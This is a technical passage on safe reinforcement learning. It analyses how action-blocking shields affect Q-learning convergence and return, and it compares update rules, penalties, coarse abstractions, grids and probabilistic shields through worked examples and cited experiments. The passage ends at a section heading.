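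With both restrictions, the values solve the equation of the restricted MDP, and the greedy policy has value V_shield. But the agent then needs the full list of permitted actions. A post-posed shield that only checks one proposed action at a time does not provide this list, although the agent can query it about each action if there are few.

### A convergence theorem whose condition a shield breaks

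Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove a result that at first looks even worse for shielding. In their model, the executed action can differ from the one the policy selected, for example because a supervisor intervened or a motor is damaged. Q-learning updates the table entry for the executed action, using the maximum value over all actions in the next state. If every state-action pair occurs infinitely often, the table converges with probability 1 to the optimal values of the unmodified MDP, in which the selected action is always executed.

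An executed action has the same effect whether the agent or the shield chose it. Overrides change how often the agent updates each Q-table entry, but not the equation the entries must satisfy.

In the vehicle example, the unmodified values are 9 for fast and 8.1 for short, so the agent would always take the short road and then propose an action it cannot execute. But the theorem's condition applies to executed pairs. A shield that always blocks fast in s1 never executes it there, so the condition fails for exactly the pairs that cause the problem. Langlois and Everitt point out that epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability, does not guarantee the condition when something can modify the actions, and no exploration method can satisfy it behind a strict shield.

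So the theorem does not show that Q-learning under a shield converges to the unshielded values, but it does apply to a guard that sometimes lets a dangerous action through. If a guard blocks the fast action 99 times out of 100, the entry for fast converges to 9, and the agent takes the short road. If the guard substitutes slow when it blocks fast, the agent earns 0.9 × (0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × 8), or about 7.21. If it substitutes retreat, the agent earns about 1.86. The long road would have earned 7.5 in either case.

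Langlois and Everitt also study Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates with the value of one actual next action instead of the maximum over next actions. Under a shield, the version that uses the executed next action never includes the values of blocked actions in its updates. Suppose again that fast starts at 10 and the shield substitutes retreat. As exploration fades, the value of short approaches 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is what the agent would actually earn there, so the agent takes the long road.

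Sarsa gets the right answer in this case because its value estimates account for the mistake it still makes in s1. If the long road were worth 5, the agent would take it and miss the 7.2 available from short and slow. The convergence theorem for this version of Sarsa also has the extra condition that its equations have a solution. Langlois and Everitt construct a case with no solution, in which an override happens only if the policy selects a certain action with probability 1.

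### The closest safe action may not be the best one

Gros and colleagues' objection concerns continuous actions, such as a steering angle. In this setting, the agent fits a function to the action values and searches for the action with the lowest value, because the values measure cost instead of reward. If that action is unsafe, a projection replaces it with the closest safe action.

For example, a controller might have two inputs, x and y, and a learned cost of x² + 9y², which is lowest at (0, 0). If safety requires x + y to be at least 2, projection picks the closest safe point, (1, 1), which has a cost of 10. But (1.8, 0.2) is also safe and has a cost of 3.6. Projection misses the better point because it uses only distance, while moving y away from 0 adds nine times as much cost as moving x by the same amount.

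Projection works if the greedy action is already safe. It also works for a single input if the safe values form an interval and the cost rises steadily on both sides of its minimum. Gros and colleagues do not estimate the loss in other cases, and they say it depends on the problem.

Their alternative is to minimise the learned cost directly over the safe actions, which gives (1.8, 0.2) in the example. They prove that this yields the best safe policy if the learned costs are correct for all safe actions in all safe states. The learned costs of unsafe actions don't have to be correct, and probably won't be, because the agent has no data about those actions. A poor fit there may even put the learned function's minimum among the unsafe actions. The entry for fast that stays at 10 is the discrete version of this error.

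"Correct" here means correct for the restricted problem, so the learning update must apply the same restriction. In the vehicle example, a table learned without a shield gives 8.1 for short and 7.5 for long. An agent that then chooses the best permitted action in each state takes the short road and goes slow, which earns 7.2. Slow is the right action in s1, but the agent should have taken the long road.

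Gros and colleagues ask for the Q-learning update to minimise only over safe actions. They exempt only Sarsa, whose next actions already come from the safe set if the agent chooses them by the same restricted minimisation. Krasowski and colleagues are therefore not quite accurate when they summarise this work as finding that Q-learning needs no adaptation if the agent credits the actions it proposes.

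### Crediting the proposed action

The summary is nevertheless right about Q-learning itself. If the agent credits its proposals with the executed outcomes, the values solve the equation of the filtered MDP:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + gamma × max over all b of Q(s′, b) ], where r and s′ follow from the action executed in place of a

The best policy for these values earns V_shield as long as the shield stays on. It also avoids the problem with projection. In the example with two inputs, proposing (0, 0) now has a learned cost of 10, the cost of its replacement. Proposing (1.8, 0.2) has a cost of 3.6, so the agent proposes it and the filter has nothing to correct. The objection to projection therefore applies when the agent learns as if the projection did not exist. This is consistent with the later theorem of Markgraf and colleagues, including Gros, that the best achievable return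 is the same whether the projection belongs to the environment or to the policy.

When the shield overrides an action, the agent can use the outcome to update the Q-table entries for both the proposed and the executed action. The outcome is a valid sample for both, and Tsitsiklis's theorem allows several entries to change at once, so the agent reaches the same limit in fewer steps.

Crediting the proposed action has a different weakness, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. All unsafe actions with the same replacement have the same value. In a table this is only wasteful, since if ten blocked actions share one replacement, the agent has to learn the same value eleven times. Q-learning only compares entries, so a tie between a blocked action and its replacement is harmless while the shield is on.

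The problem is more serious for methods that improve a policy by small steps in the direction of higher value. Where many unsafe actions project to the same safe action, they all have the same value, so there is no slope to follow back to the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated quadrotor in a fixed state. After 50 improvement steps, the policy still proposed an unsafe action, and that action did not project to the best safe one. They add that errors in the learned values can reduce the problem, presumably by giving the flat region some slope.

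The theorem about the best return still holds in this case, but the algorithm doesn't reach that return. Of the three losses, this is a learning shortfall, which tabular Q-learning doesn't have in the limit.

### Punishing the proposed action

A common response to aliasing is to subtract a penalty p from the reward whenever the shield intervenes. In tabular Q-learning, this does not change the best executed policy, even though the agent now maximises something other than the return.

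Let a be a blocked action that the shield replaces with a′. Proposing a or a′ leads to the same next states and the same rewards, except for the penalty. So

Q(s, a) = Q(s, a′) − p

A blocked action is therefore always worth less than its replacement, so it never attains the maximum. The values of the permitted actions then solve the equation of the restricted MDP and contain no penalty. With a penalty of 1, fast is worth 7 or 1 in the example, depending on the replacement. Slow is still worth 8, so the two roads keep their values of 7.2 and 7.5. If the shield chooses replacements at random, fast is worth their average value minus p, which is still less than the value of the best replacement.

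This argument requires that the agent can propose a′ itself. It may not be able to, for example if the replacement comes from a backup controller with its own manoeuvres. Suppose only the shield could use slow, and the agent had to choose between fast and retreat. From s1, the agent would do best to propose fast and let the shield slow the vehicle down, for a return of 8. A penalty above 6 would make it choose retreat, for a return of 2.

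The size of the punishment also matters if it replaces the reward instead of being subtracted from it. Alshiekh and colleagues describe this variant and require only that the punishment be negative. Suppose every step gives a reward of −5 and the punishment is −1. The agent then learns a value for a blocked action that is 4 higher than the value of its replacement, so it learns to choose actions that the shield will override. To prevent this, the punishment must be lower than the reward for the replacement action.

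Markgraf and colleagues note that a penalty changes the goal of learning. This can affect the outcome for a policy that always contains some randomness. If the best action lies at the edge of the safe set, random variations around it will sometimes trigger the penalty, and the policy will move away from the edge. Q-learning avoids this because its update uses the value of the best action in the next state, whatever the agent does while exploring.

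### Ranked lists and two grid worlds

A shield that receives a ranked list of actions picks the replacement itself only if it blocks every action on the list. The agent can then update the Q-values of all the listed actions and the replacement. It can assign the blocked actions either the reward from the executed action or a punishment.

The entry for an overridden action now has no fixed equation, because the action that replaces it depends on the rest of the list, and the order of the list changes as the table changes. The maximum in the update is still correct in the limit if the agent uses the executed reward. The entry is then an average of outcomes of permitted actions, which cannot stay above the value of the best permitted action.

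If the agent's list contains all actions, the replacement is also no longer arbitrary. The shield executes the permitted action with the highest Q-table entry, exactly as if the agent had chosen from a preemptive shield's list. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses Q-learning in this way, reading the best permitted action directly from the table.

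The theory thus predicts the same final return with or without punishment, and whether the lists are short or long. Alshiekh and colleagues got a different result in one of their two grid worlds. In both, a robot learned to visit coloured regions in a given order, using tabular Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration. It received a reward for completing the sequence and a penalty for breaking a safety rule.

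In the larger world of 15 by 9 cells, the robot had to avoid the walls and another agent that circled the centre. Alshiekh and colleagues tried lists of one and three actions, with and without punishment for overridden actions. Only the list of three without punishment led to the optimal path. The other shielded versions settled on worse paths but never broke the rule.

The smaller world, 9 by 9 cells, contained four bombs on which the robot must not stay too long. The robot reached the maximum reward with a shield that used a list of three actions and punishments, and also without a shield, after some violations. The only version that fell short had no shield and a large penalty for unsafe actions. Punishing overridden actions is therefore not always harmful.

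Alshiekh and colleagues do not explain why it coincided with worse paths in the larger world. The effect of the list's length is easier to explain. A list of three left out only one of the robot's four possible moves, so the shield always executed the permitted move that the robot ranked highest. With a list of one, the shield chose the replacement, which could push the robot off a good path during training. The longer list also allowed up to four updates per step, compared with two. Both effects influence how fast the robot learns, and the experiment ended after a finite number of episodes.

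The effect of punishment could have the same cause, or the table may not have recorded the other agent's position. A move that is dangerous at one moment and harmless at the next would then have a single entry. If the shield blocked the move a quarter of the time, the entry would fall by about a quarter of the punishment, and a slightly longer path that avoided the other agent would look better. This would break the condition that the agent observes everything that determines the shield's response, so it would not be a counterexample to the argument about penalties.

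In the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues, by contrast, penalizing the agent for proposing unsafe actions worked best, while crediting the executed action lowered performance when the shield replaced actions. But they averaged their results over five deep reinforcement learning algorithms, only one of which was a deep Q-network, and the other four could benefit from a penalty because of action aliasing. Neither experiment tests what tabular Q-learning converges to.

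### Adding a shield after training

Shielding a finished policy is convenient if the agent was trained in a simulator where crashes were harmless, but the agent then can't adapt to the shield. In the vehicle example, an agent trained without a shield learns to choose *short*, then *fast*. When the shield is added, the system earns 7.2 if the replacement action is *slow* and 1.8 if it is *retreat*.

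If the trained policy is optimal without the shield, the loss, V_free minus the executed return, is exactly the expected sum of the discounted losses from each override. Each override loses the unshielded value of the proposed action minus that of the executed action, discounted by the number of steps since the start. For slow, the loss is 0.9 × (9 − 8) = 0.9, so the executed return is 8.1 − 0.9 = 7.2. For retreat, the loss is 0.9 × (9 − 2) = 6.3, so the executed return is 8.1 − 6.3 = 1.8. The loss is therefore small if overrides are rare, come late, or replace an action with one that is nearly as good.

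*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some rules the loss can be made as small as one likes. Its shield also enforces requirements that something happen again and again, such as a robot returning to its charging station. It works on policies that choose each action with some probability. The longer the robot goes without making a required move, the more the shield raises the probability of such moves. An enforcement parameter controls how quickly the probability rises.

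With discounting, early rewards make up nearly all of the return. If the enforcement parameter is small enough, the shield hardly changes the early part of a run and intervenes mostly later, when rewards add almost nothing to the return. For any ε above zero, there are settings for which the shielded policy earns at least the unshielded return minus ε. One example, from Wen and colleagues, is a system that earns 10 per step but must eventually leave. No policy is optimal there, but a shield can get arbitrarily close to the upper limit.

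The theorem assumes, however, that the rule can still be satisfied from every state. Ordinary safety rules don't meet this assumption because they cannot be satisfied from some states, such as the crash in the vehicle example. In that example, no setting of the parameter brings the return of a crash-free policy above 7.5, let alone close to 8.1. For such rules, Anand and colleagues recommend learning under a preemptive shield first. Adding their shield afterwards lowers the return by at most ε compared with the policy learned under the safety restriction.

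They prove a similar bound for the average reward per step, which weights late rewards as heavily as early ones. This bound covers requirements to visit certain states infinitely often and assumes that every state can be reached from every other. A related bound on the amount of interference holds only if the rule forbids no actions, because a forbidden action must be blocked completely, however gentle the other settings are. In tests on 383 random grids, stronger enforcement increased visits to the required cells but reduced reward. The reward fell faster when these cells were far from the rewarding ones.

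### Choosing the replacement by its consequences

In the limit, the choice of replacement action doesn't affect an agent's return if the agent credits rewards to the actions it proposes and can propose every permitted action itself. During training, the choice affects which actions the agent tries. Krasowski and colleagues point out that random replacement makes all safe actions more likely by the same amount, whereas a fixed replacement makes the agent try one action disproportionately often. If a shield is added after training, the replacement can determine whether the system completes its task.

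Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, choose the replacement action by simulating what would follow. Dyna-Q is a version of Q-learning that also updates its table from transitions simulated with a model. Their shield checks whether the trained policy is safe for a certain number of future steps, the prediction horizon. If not, it copies the part of the table covering nearby states and retrains the copy in simulation, replacing unsafe actions. Each update credits the proposed action with the outcome of the action executed in the simulation. The agent then uses the copy to pick its next action, and a final check ensures that this action is safe.

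In effect, this solves a small piece of the filtered MDP whenever the shield detects that the original policy is unsafe. Jin and colleagues argue that the copied values converge to the best safe values under suitable learning settings if the model is complete, the environment does not change, and the horizon is long enough that looking further ahead adds no new states. With a shorter horizon, the shield can miss the best decision. In the vehicle example, a shield that checks only the next move allows the short road and detects the danger in s1, where the agent can earn at most 7.2. A shield that checks two moves detects it in s0, where the long road is still available.

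Jin and colleagues tested the method on small grids that differed from those used in training. In one, new obstacles blocked the learned path. A standard shield that replaced every unsafe move with "stop" kept the agent safe but left it stuck in front of the obstacle forever. A prediction horizon of 0 led to an endless loop. With a horizon of 1, the agent reached the goal in 1.062 times the optimal number of steps, and with a horizon of 2, in 1.046 times. The small excess comes from occasional random actions, which they kept so that the agent could escape loops. The longer horizon raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

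In the other grid, a gate on the learned path stayed closed until the third time step. "Stop" was the ideal replacement because the agent waited and then walked through. With the predictive shield at a horizon of 1, the agent took 1.058 times the optimal number of steps, while an agent retrained with the gate took 1.354 times. If the gate had stayed closed longer, walking around would have been better, but the standard shield would have kept the agent waiting. A small change in the environment can therefore make an ideal fixed replacement useless.

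### Which rules restore the no-loss result

The update rules that work all correct the entries for permitted actions using the outcomes of those actions, and they prevent blocked actions from raising a state's value above what the best permitted action can earn. If both conditions hold in the limit, errors shrink as they do in the restricted MDP, and the entries for permitted actions converge to that MDP's values.

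Restricting the maximum to permitted actions satisfies the second requirement. Crediting the proposed action also satisfies it, because a blocked action is then worth no more than its replacement, and a large enough penalty makes it worth less. Crediting only executed actions while maximising over all actions satisfies it only if the blocked actions' initial Q-values are low enough. Training without a shield violates it whenever a blocked action would have yielded the highest return.

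The executed policy then earns V_shield if the agent chooses only permitted actions or if the shield replaces a top-ranked blocked action with one of the best permitted ones. The second condition always holds under the rule that credits proposals, because a blocked action can tie for the highest entry only if its replacement is just as good.

The objection to overriding is therefore correct about several common designs, including adding a shield to a finished policy, but it does not refute the theorem of Oh and colleagues. When Q-values are stored in a table, the shield is fixed and the agent observes the shield's memory, the loss comes from the update rule, and changing one line of the algorithm removes it. No update rule can recover the return that is unattainable because the shield blocks safe actions.

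## The case that the loss lies in coarse models of danger

With a suitable update rule, Q-learning under a fixed shield approaches V_shield. How far V_shield lies below V_safe depends on the shield's model of danger, and a crude model can make the shield block most of the safe actions. The agent can't discover this from experience because it has no data on the blocked actions.

### Learning inside a permitted set

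The idea of computing a set of safe policies and then optimising within it predates shielded reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues built on a 2002 paper by Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz about permissive strategies.

Wen and colleagues also report a loss of return that they attribute to strategies missing from the permitted set. On a 4-by-4 grid, a robot had to avoid another robot and also keep returning to two corners, provided that the other robot kept visiting the remaining two. Because the robot could postpone these visits for any number of moves, the best return should have been almost the same as without them, but the learned return was lower. In a test on a smaller grid, they limited the number of moves between visits. Raising the limit from 4 to 6 added 0.77 to the return, but raising it from 14 to 20 added only 0.16.

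Junges and colleagues measure the loss more directly, for a rule that limits the probability of failure. They compute a set of safe policies, use Q-learning to find the one with the lowest cost, then exclude that policy and compute another set. In one test, a robot explores a grid and must stay in contact with its controller over unreliable channels while using little energy. The best policy in the first set had a cost of 113.3, compared with 54.5 for the best safe policy overall. After three sets, the lowest cost found was 57.3. In another test, where a robot avoids a janitor, the first set already contained the best safe policy.

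Both groups computed their sets from a full model of how the environment moves. Alshiekh and colleagues used an abstraction instead, so the effort depends only on the safety rule and the parts of the environment relevant to it. This makes larger problems manageable but also adds a new source of over-blocking.

### Why extra behaviour can only shrink the permitted set

To build an abstraction, Alshiekh and colleagues first choose a function that gives each environment state a label, such as the water level. The abstraction is an automaton that reads labels and actions one by one. It is conservative if no sequence the real MDP can produce takes the automaton to its error state.

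Suppose wear on a pump affects how fast water flows. An engineer can safely leave wear out of the model by allowing every flow that any degree of wear could cause. Fixing wear at a typical value also simplifies the model, but it excludes flows that the real pump can produce. In *Uppaal Coshy*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) present a shielding tool that sets omitted variables to their starting values, and warn that a careless choice can make the shield unsafe.

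The hot water tank shows why an abstraction must not omit real behaviour. Its shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres because the level could rise by 6 litres in the three seconds before the valve may close again. If the abstraction wrongly assumed an outflow of at least 1 litre per second, the level could rise by only 3 litres in that time, and the shield would allow the agent to open the valve at 96 litres. The real tank, which holds 100 litres, could then overflow, because a 6-litre rise would bring the total to 102.

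Adding behaviour is safe but can reduce the return. Take two conservative abstractions with the same states, where the coarser one allows everything the finer one allows and more. In the coarser game, the opponent has all its old replies and some new ones. If the agent can avoid errors forever in the coarser game, it can therefore also do so in the finer one, so the coarser game's winning region lies inside the finer game's. An action that is certain to stay in the smaller region despite the extra replies is also certain to stay in the larger region without them. The finer shield therefore permits every action that the coarser one permits, and the best return from a smaller set of policies cannot be higher:

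V_shield (coarse) ≤ V_shield (fine) ≤ V_shield (exact) = V_safe

Most states in the tank's game are winning, and the shield works the same way at low levels as at high levels. After the valve closes, up to 3 litres may flow out before it is allowed to open again, so the shield opens the valve when the level gets too low and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues report that Q-learning found an optimal policy both with and without this shield, so the safety margins caused no loss in that test.

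If the abstraction allowed an inflow of up to 4 litres per second, the shield would forbid opening the valve above 87 litres. This would not reduce performance if the heater worked most efficiently with the tank half full, but it could reduce it a lot if the heater worked most efficiently with the tank nearly full. If the abstraction allowed up to 40 litres per second, three seconds of inflow could overfill even an empty tank, so opening the valve would never be safe. Leaving it closed would eventually let the tank run dry. The winning region would therefore be empty, although the real tank is easy to control. Könighofer and colleagues note that no shield exists when there is no safe action, and they suggest lowering the safety requirements if possible, but in this case a better abstraction would be enough.

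### How large the loss can be

A shield can block many actions and still permit a good policy. What matters is the best action it leaves in each state.

Let V(s) be the best safe return from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in s and following a best safe policy afterwards. If the rule or the shield has memory, s includes it. Suppose that in every state the agent can reach under the shield, there is a permitted action a with

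Q(s, a) ≥ V(s) − ε

Let π be a policy that always takes such an action, and write V_π(s) for its return from s. Its shortfall in s is the loss from the action itself plus the discounted shortfall from the next state s′:

V(s) − V_π(s) = [V(s) − Q(s, a)] + gamma × expected value of [V(s′) − V_π(s′)]

The first term on the right is at most ε. If D is the largest shortfall in any of these states, then D ≤ ε + gamma × D, and so D ≤ ε / (1 − gamma). The shield permits π, which gives

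V_safe − V_shield ≤ ε / (1 − gamma)

With gamma at 0.9, over-blocking reduces the return by at most ten times ε. The loss reaches this bound if the agent loses ε at every step. For example, if a machine could safely earn 1 per step but its shield permits only an action that earns 0.9, ε is 0.1 and the return falls from 10 to 9. The loss is often much smaller. In the vehicle example, a shield that blocks fast and the long road loses 0.3 once, in s0, while the bound is 3.

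The condition has to hold in later states too. If that shield also blocked slow in s1, the Q-value of the short road would still be only 0.3 below that of the long road, because Q(s, a) is calculated for the best safe behaviour afterwards. But the vehicle would have to retreat in s1, so the total loss would be 0.3 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.7.

### Why counting blocked actions is misleading

In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015), Dräger, Forejt and colleagues measure permissiveness by giving each blocked action a penalty. In their simplest scheme, they add up the penalties over all states. They intend the totals for comparing strategies and say the numbers need not have an intuitive meaning.

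Even such comparisons can mislead, because Junges and colleagues found that highly permissive sets often leave the agent with few reachable states. The program that computes the set can safely permit every action in an unreachable state, and these actions all add to the count. They therefore suggest counting only reachable states. That count still doesn't reflect the value of each action. For instance, blocking retreat in s1 loses no value as long as slow is available.

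Suppose that s1 is a dry junction, and that the abstraction does not distinguish it from an icy one where any action may end in a crash. The merged state allows everything that can happen at either junction, so the opponent can answer every action there with a crash. The state therefore lies outside the winning region, and the shield blocks the short road, which leads to it. The cost depends on what the long road pays:

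| Long road pays | V_free | V_safe | V_shield | Cost of the rule | Cost of over-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 7 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The mistake causes no loss as long as the long road's reward is at least 7.2, the value of taking the short road and going slow. Below that, the loss grows by as much as the reward falls. The shield is the same in all three rows, so the shield alone doesn't determine the loss from over-blocking.

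Counting permitted actions would not show the difference between the two shields. The exact shield blocks only *fast*. The coarse shield blocks only *short*, if we count every action in s1 as permitted even though the vehicle can no longer reach that state. Both shields then permit four of the five actions.

### Chance as an opponent

Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that treating chance as an opponent may be too conservative. It doesn't reduce the return if the rule forbids any risk and the abstraction is exact, but it can reduce the return a lot if the rule tolerates a small risk. Suppose a drone would hit a building only after three bad gusts in a row, each with a probability of 5%. The crash would happen once in 8,000 attempts, but the game treats it as certain.

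Even an absolute rule, like the one Oh and colleagues use, becomes a problem when disturbances have no upper limit. If the strength of a gust follows a normal distribution, arbitrarily strong gusts are possible. If a strong enough gust could carry the drone into a building from anywhere, no state is safe. Engineers then have to ignore gusts above some strength, and how much the shield blocks depends on the cutoff they choose.

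### Grids over continuous states

Engineers often divide a continuous state space, such as one of positions and speeds, into a grid of rectangular cells. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, let the opponent move from one cell to another if the chosen action can take at least one state in the first cell to a state in the second. The shield permits the same actions throughout a cell, so the worst state in the cell determines what the agent may do in all the others.

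These errors accumulate. After each move, the real system is at one point in the new cell, but the opponent may continue from any point in it. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an object that circles a round obstacle at a constant distance. Every position outside the obstacle is safe, but on a coarse square grid the opponent can shift the object inwards a little in each cell until it hits the obstacle, so no cell remains safe. If the grid instead uses the angle and the distance from the centre, the opponent can't move the object to a closer ring of cells, and only cells that touch the obstacle are unsafe.

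In another test, a cart balances a pole. A 20-by-20 grid of angles and angular velocities had no safe cells, while a 30-by-30 grid produced a shield. After a change of coordinates, a 20-by-20 grid was enough. With exact transitions, a finer grid always permits at least as much if it subdivides the old cells, as a 40-by-40 grid would. A 30-by-30 grid doesn't subdivide them, because some of its cells overlap more than one cell of the 20-by-20 grid.

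Finer grids take more computation, since halving the cell width in d dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 2^d. In the 2023 paper, an agent has to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it. A shield with guaranteed safety required 3.6 million cells and 41 hours of computation. A cruder calculation of the ball's movement, with time steps twice as long, took more than 24 hours and classified even the starting state as unsafe.

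Brorholt and colleagues therefore simulated the system from a few evenly spaced points in each cell, which took 19 minutes with four points per dimension. This method can miss transitions, so the abstraction is no longer guaranteed to be conservative, and the evidence for safety is only statistical. On a coarser grid with two points per dimension, they found a run that broke the rule.

The results for a voltage converter show how added behaviour shrinks the winning region. With about 310,000 cells and two points per dimension, the method produced a shield. With three or four points, which can reveal more transitions, the starting state was no longer in the winning region. It was in the region again when the grid had 1.7 million cells.

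The return lost to a poor grid is harder to measure. In the 2024 paper, an agent steers a satellite past obstacles to collect rewards. It earned 0.786 under a shield with 176,400 square cells, and 1.499 under a shield with 27,300 cells based on angle and distance. The square grid had wrongly marked a large area around the central obstacle as unsafe. But the agent earned only 1.123 without a shield, although it could have followed the policy that earned 1.499. The unshielded agent's learning therefore fell short by at least 0.376, and differences in learning may also explain part of the gap between the two shields. Neither shield permits everything the other does, so we can't use the nesting argument to determine which one has the higher V_shield.

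A grid also covers only a limited range of states, so *Uppaal Coshy* lets the user choose whether leaving the grid counts as safe or unsafe. If it counts as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already moving fast, because the ball might exceed the speeds that the grid covers. Counting it as safe permits more actions, but this is justified only if the ball can't break the safety rule outside the grid. The tool also saves memory by merging neighbouring cells that have the same permitted actions, without changing what the shield permits.

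### Short look-ahead and missing information

One filter that Oh and colleagues tested simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy. It accepts the action only if the simulated car safely comes almost to a stop within those steps. A stopped car remains safe, so this check is sound. But it rejects actions after which the car could have stayed safe without stopping.

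Suppose braking reduces a car's speed by 2 metres per second at each step. A filter that simulates five braking steps limits the car to 10 metres per second, even on an empty road. Simulating 20 steps raises the limit to 40. A car that can stop within five steps can also stop within 20, so a longer look-ahead permits everything a shorter one does.

A shield that can't observe the whole state can permit only actions that are safe in every state consistent with its observations. Two such states may each have a safe action but none in common. If a vehicle must go slow at one junction and retreat at another, a shield that can't tell them apart has no safe action at either, and must keep the vehicle away from both. Similarly, a grid based on the bouncing ball's height and energy marked every cell as unsafe, because both can be the same whether the ball is rising or falling. The shield can sometimes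 avoid this problem by remembering earlier observations, for example if only one of the junctions lies on the road the vehicle took.

Könighofer and colleagues note that computing policies under partial observation is hard or even undecidable. It is still possible to build a conservative shield, which permits only some of the safe actions, and they cite work by Carr and colleagues that does so for non-trivial examples.

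### When the filter is not perfect

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that an overly restrictive safe set may hinder performance, and they call the filter in their theorem "idealized". They advise using "the most permissive safety filter that is available". But their theorem does not quantify how much an imperfect filter can reduce return.

If a fixed filter always leaves the agent a safe action within ε of the best safe value, an agent that converges to the best permitted policy loses at most ε / (1 − gamma) compared with V_safe. This condition is hard to check because the best safe values are usually unknown.

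For imperfect filters, Oh and colleagues rely on experiments with a simulated car. The agent observes 40 quantities in one task and 72 in the other, far too many for a grid. One of their filters uses a neural network to estimate how safe a state is and intervenes when the estimate falls below a threshold. For each task, they tried several thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and the fewest violations, 0.4 in one task and 0.1 in the other. They therefore tuned the filter to each task's return, although they present it as independent of the task. It also let some violations through, so it was too permissive in some places and may have been too strict in others.

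The filter that checks whether the car can stop prevented all violations, and agents trained with it earned at least as much reward as unfiltered agents. This is encouraging, but over-blocking may still have reduced the reward, because V_safe is unknown in these tasks and the unfiltered agents may also have learned suboptimal policies.

It is easier to find an upper limit on the loss from over-blocking. V_safe cannot exceed V_free, so the loss is at most V_free minus V_shield. Junges and colleagues use this idea when they compare their learned policy with a lower bound on the cost of any policy, safe or not. In the janitor test, their policy had a cost of 88.6 and the lower bound was 84, so a better permitted set could have lowered the cost by at most 4.6. The comparison was of little use in the explorer test. A robot that never contacts its controller uses almost no energy, so the lower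 bound was only 0.3, while the best safe policy had a cost of 54.5.

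## Why thresholds on single actions fit badly with a limit on total risk

An exact model of danger is guaranteed to prevent over-blocking only if the safety rule forbids all risk. The risk limit of Heck and colleagues, here called v, applies to the total probability of failure over a whole run, however a policy spreads that risk over its actions.

A classical shield makes no use of this limit. If every useful action carries a tiny risk, it blocks them all.

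In one experiment by Heck and colleagues, an agent crosses a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. An agent trained for reward alone fell into the pit with probability 0.125. A classical shield reduced this to zero, but it permitted only 2% of the agent's actions, even when the limit on total risk was 0.1 or 0.2.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

A well-known attempt to loosen the classical shield comes from Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. Let risk(s, a) be the probability of failure if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. Let risk(s) be the lowest such value among all actions in s. For a number delta between 0 and 1, the delta-shield permits a if

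delta × risk(s, a) ≤ risk(s)

A higher delta makes the shield stricter. With delta at 0, the shield blocks nothing. At 0.5, it permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest one, and at 1, it permits only the safest actions.

Jansen and colleagues chose a relative test because in some states every action is dangerous, and an absolute threshold could leave the agent with no action at all. The safest action always passes the relative test. The test also needs no memory, so if delta stays constant, the restricted MDP has the same states as the original and Q-learning converges to V_shield as before. (Jansen and colleagues also suggest lowering delta whenever the agent stops making progress, which would break this condition.)

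If a state has a risk-free action, risk(s) is 0, and for any delta above 0 the ratio test permits only actions with zero risk. These actions lead only to states that also have a risk-free action. So if a run starts where a risk-free policy exists, the delta-shield permits exactly the same actions as a classical shield throughout the run. All the test environments of Heck and colleagues have such a policy, and in all of them the delta-shield blocked every risky action, whatever the value of delta.

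In the vehicle example, slow and retreat have no risk in s1, so the delta-shield blocks fast unless delta is 0. Suppose instead that slow and retreat each led to a crash once in 10,000 tries. The shield would then permit fast, which has a risk of 0.1, if delta were 0.001 or less. But in another state where the safest action had a risk of 0.01, the same delta would permit an action certain to cause a crash.

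An additive version avoids this by limiting the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio. A third version uses an absolute threshold. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) compute a shield from recorded data. The shield permits an action only if the agent can still meet the safety requirement with at least a set probability from the current state on. They say that, to keep the computation manageable, they ignore the risk the agent has already taken.

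### Small risks that add up

Heck and colleagues use a small example to show why ignoring past risk matters. An agent chooses twice between a careful action and a risky one that causes immediate failure with probability 0.1. A final step then carries a risk of 0.1 regardless of these choices. The total risk is 0.1 with two careful actions, 0.19 with one risky action and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271 with two. If the limit is 0.2, the agent may take one risky action but not two.

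No delta-shield can express this rule. At both decisions, the safest action has a risk of 0.1 and the risky one 0.19, so the shield either permits both risky actions or blocks both. With delta at 0.5, it permits both, and the total risk can reach 0.271. With delta at 0.6, it blocks both, and the agent cannot take any of the extra risk the rule allows. Whether the second risky action is acceptable depends on the first decision, which the shield does not record.

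The mismatch grows with the length of a run. If an agent makes 20 decisions and each permitted action carries an immediate risk of up to 1%, the total risk can reach 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Engineers would have to lower the threshold to about 0.5% to guarantee a total risk of at most 10%. The shield would then also block an action with a 5% risk that the agent would take only once.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that "a sequence of bad choices" can break the safety requirement with high probability. A reward-maximising agent may well make such a sequence of choices. If risky actions earn more reward than careful ones, Q-learning converges to a policy that takes every risk the shield permits.

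They also consider a stricter test, which assumes the agent will make the worst possible choices after the current action and permits the action only if the resulting risk stays below a threshold. This guarantees a limit on the risk from that point on, but they warn that it may leave states without any permitted action and restrict the agent too much. In their experiments, they kept the relative test and counted only failures within the next ten steps, partly because the probability of failure over an unlimited time is often 1.

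### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

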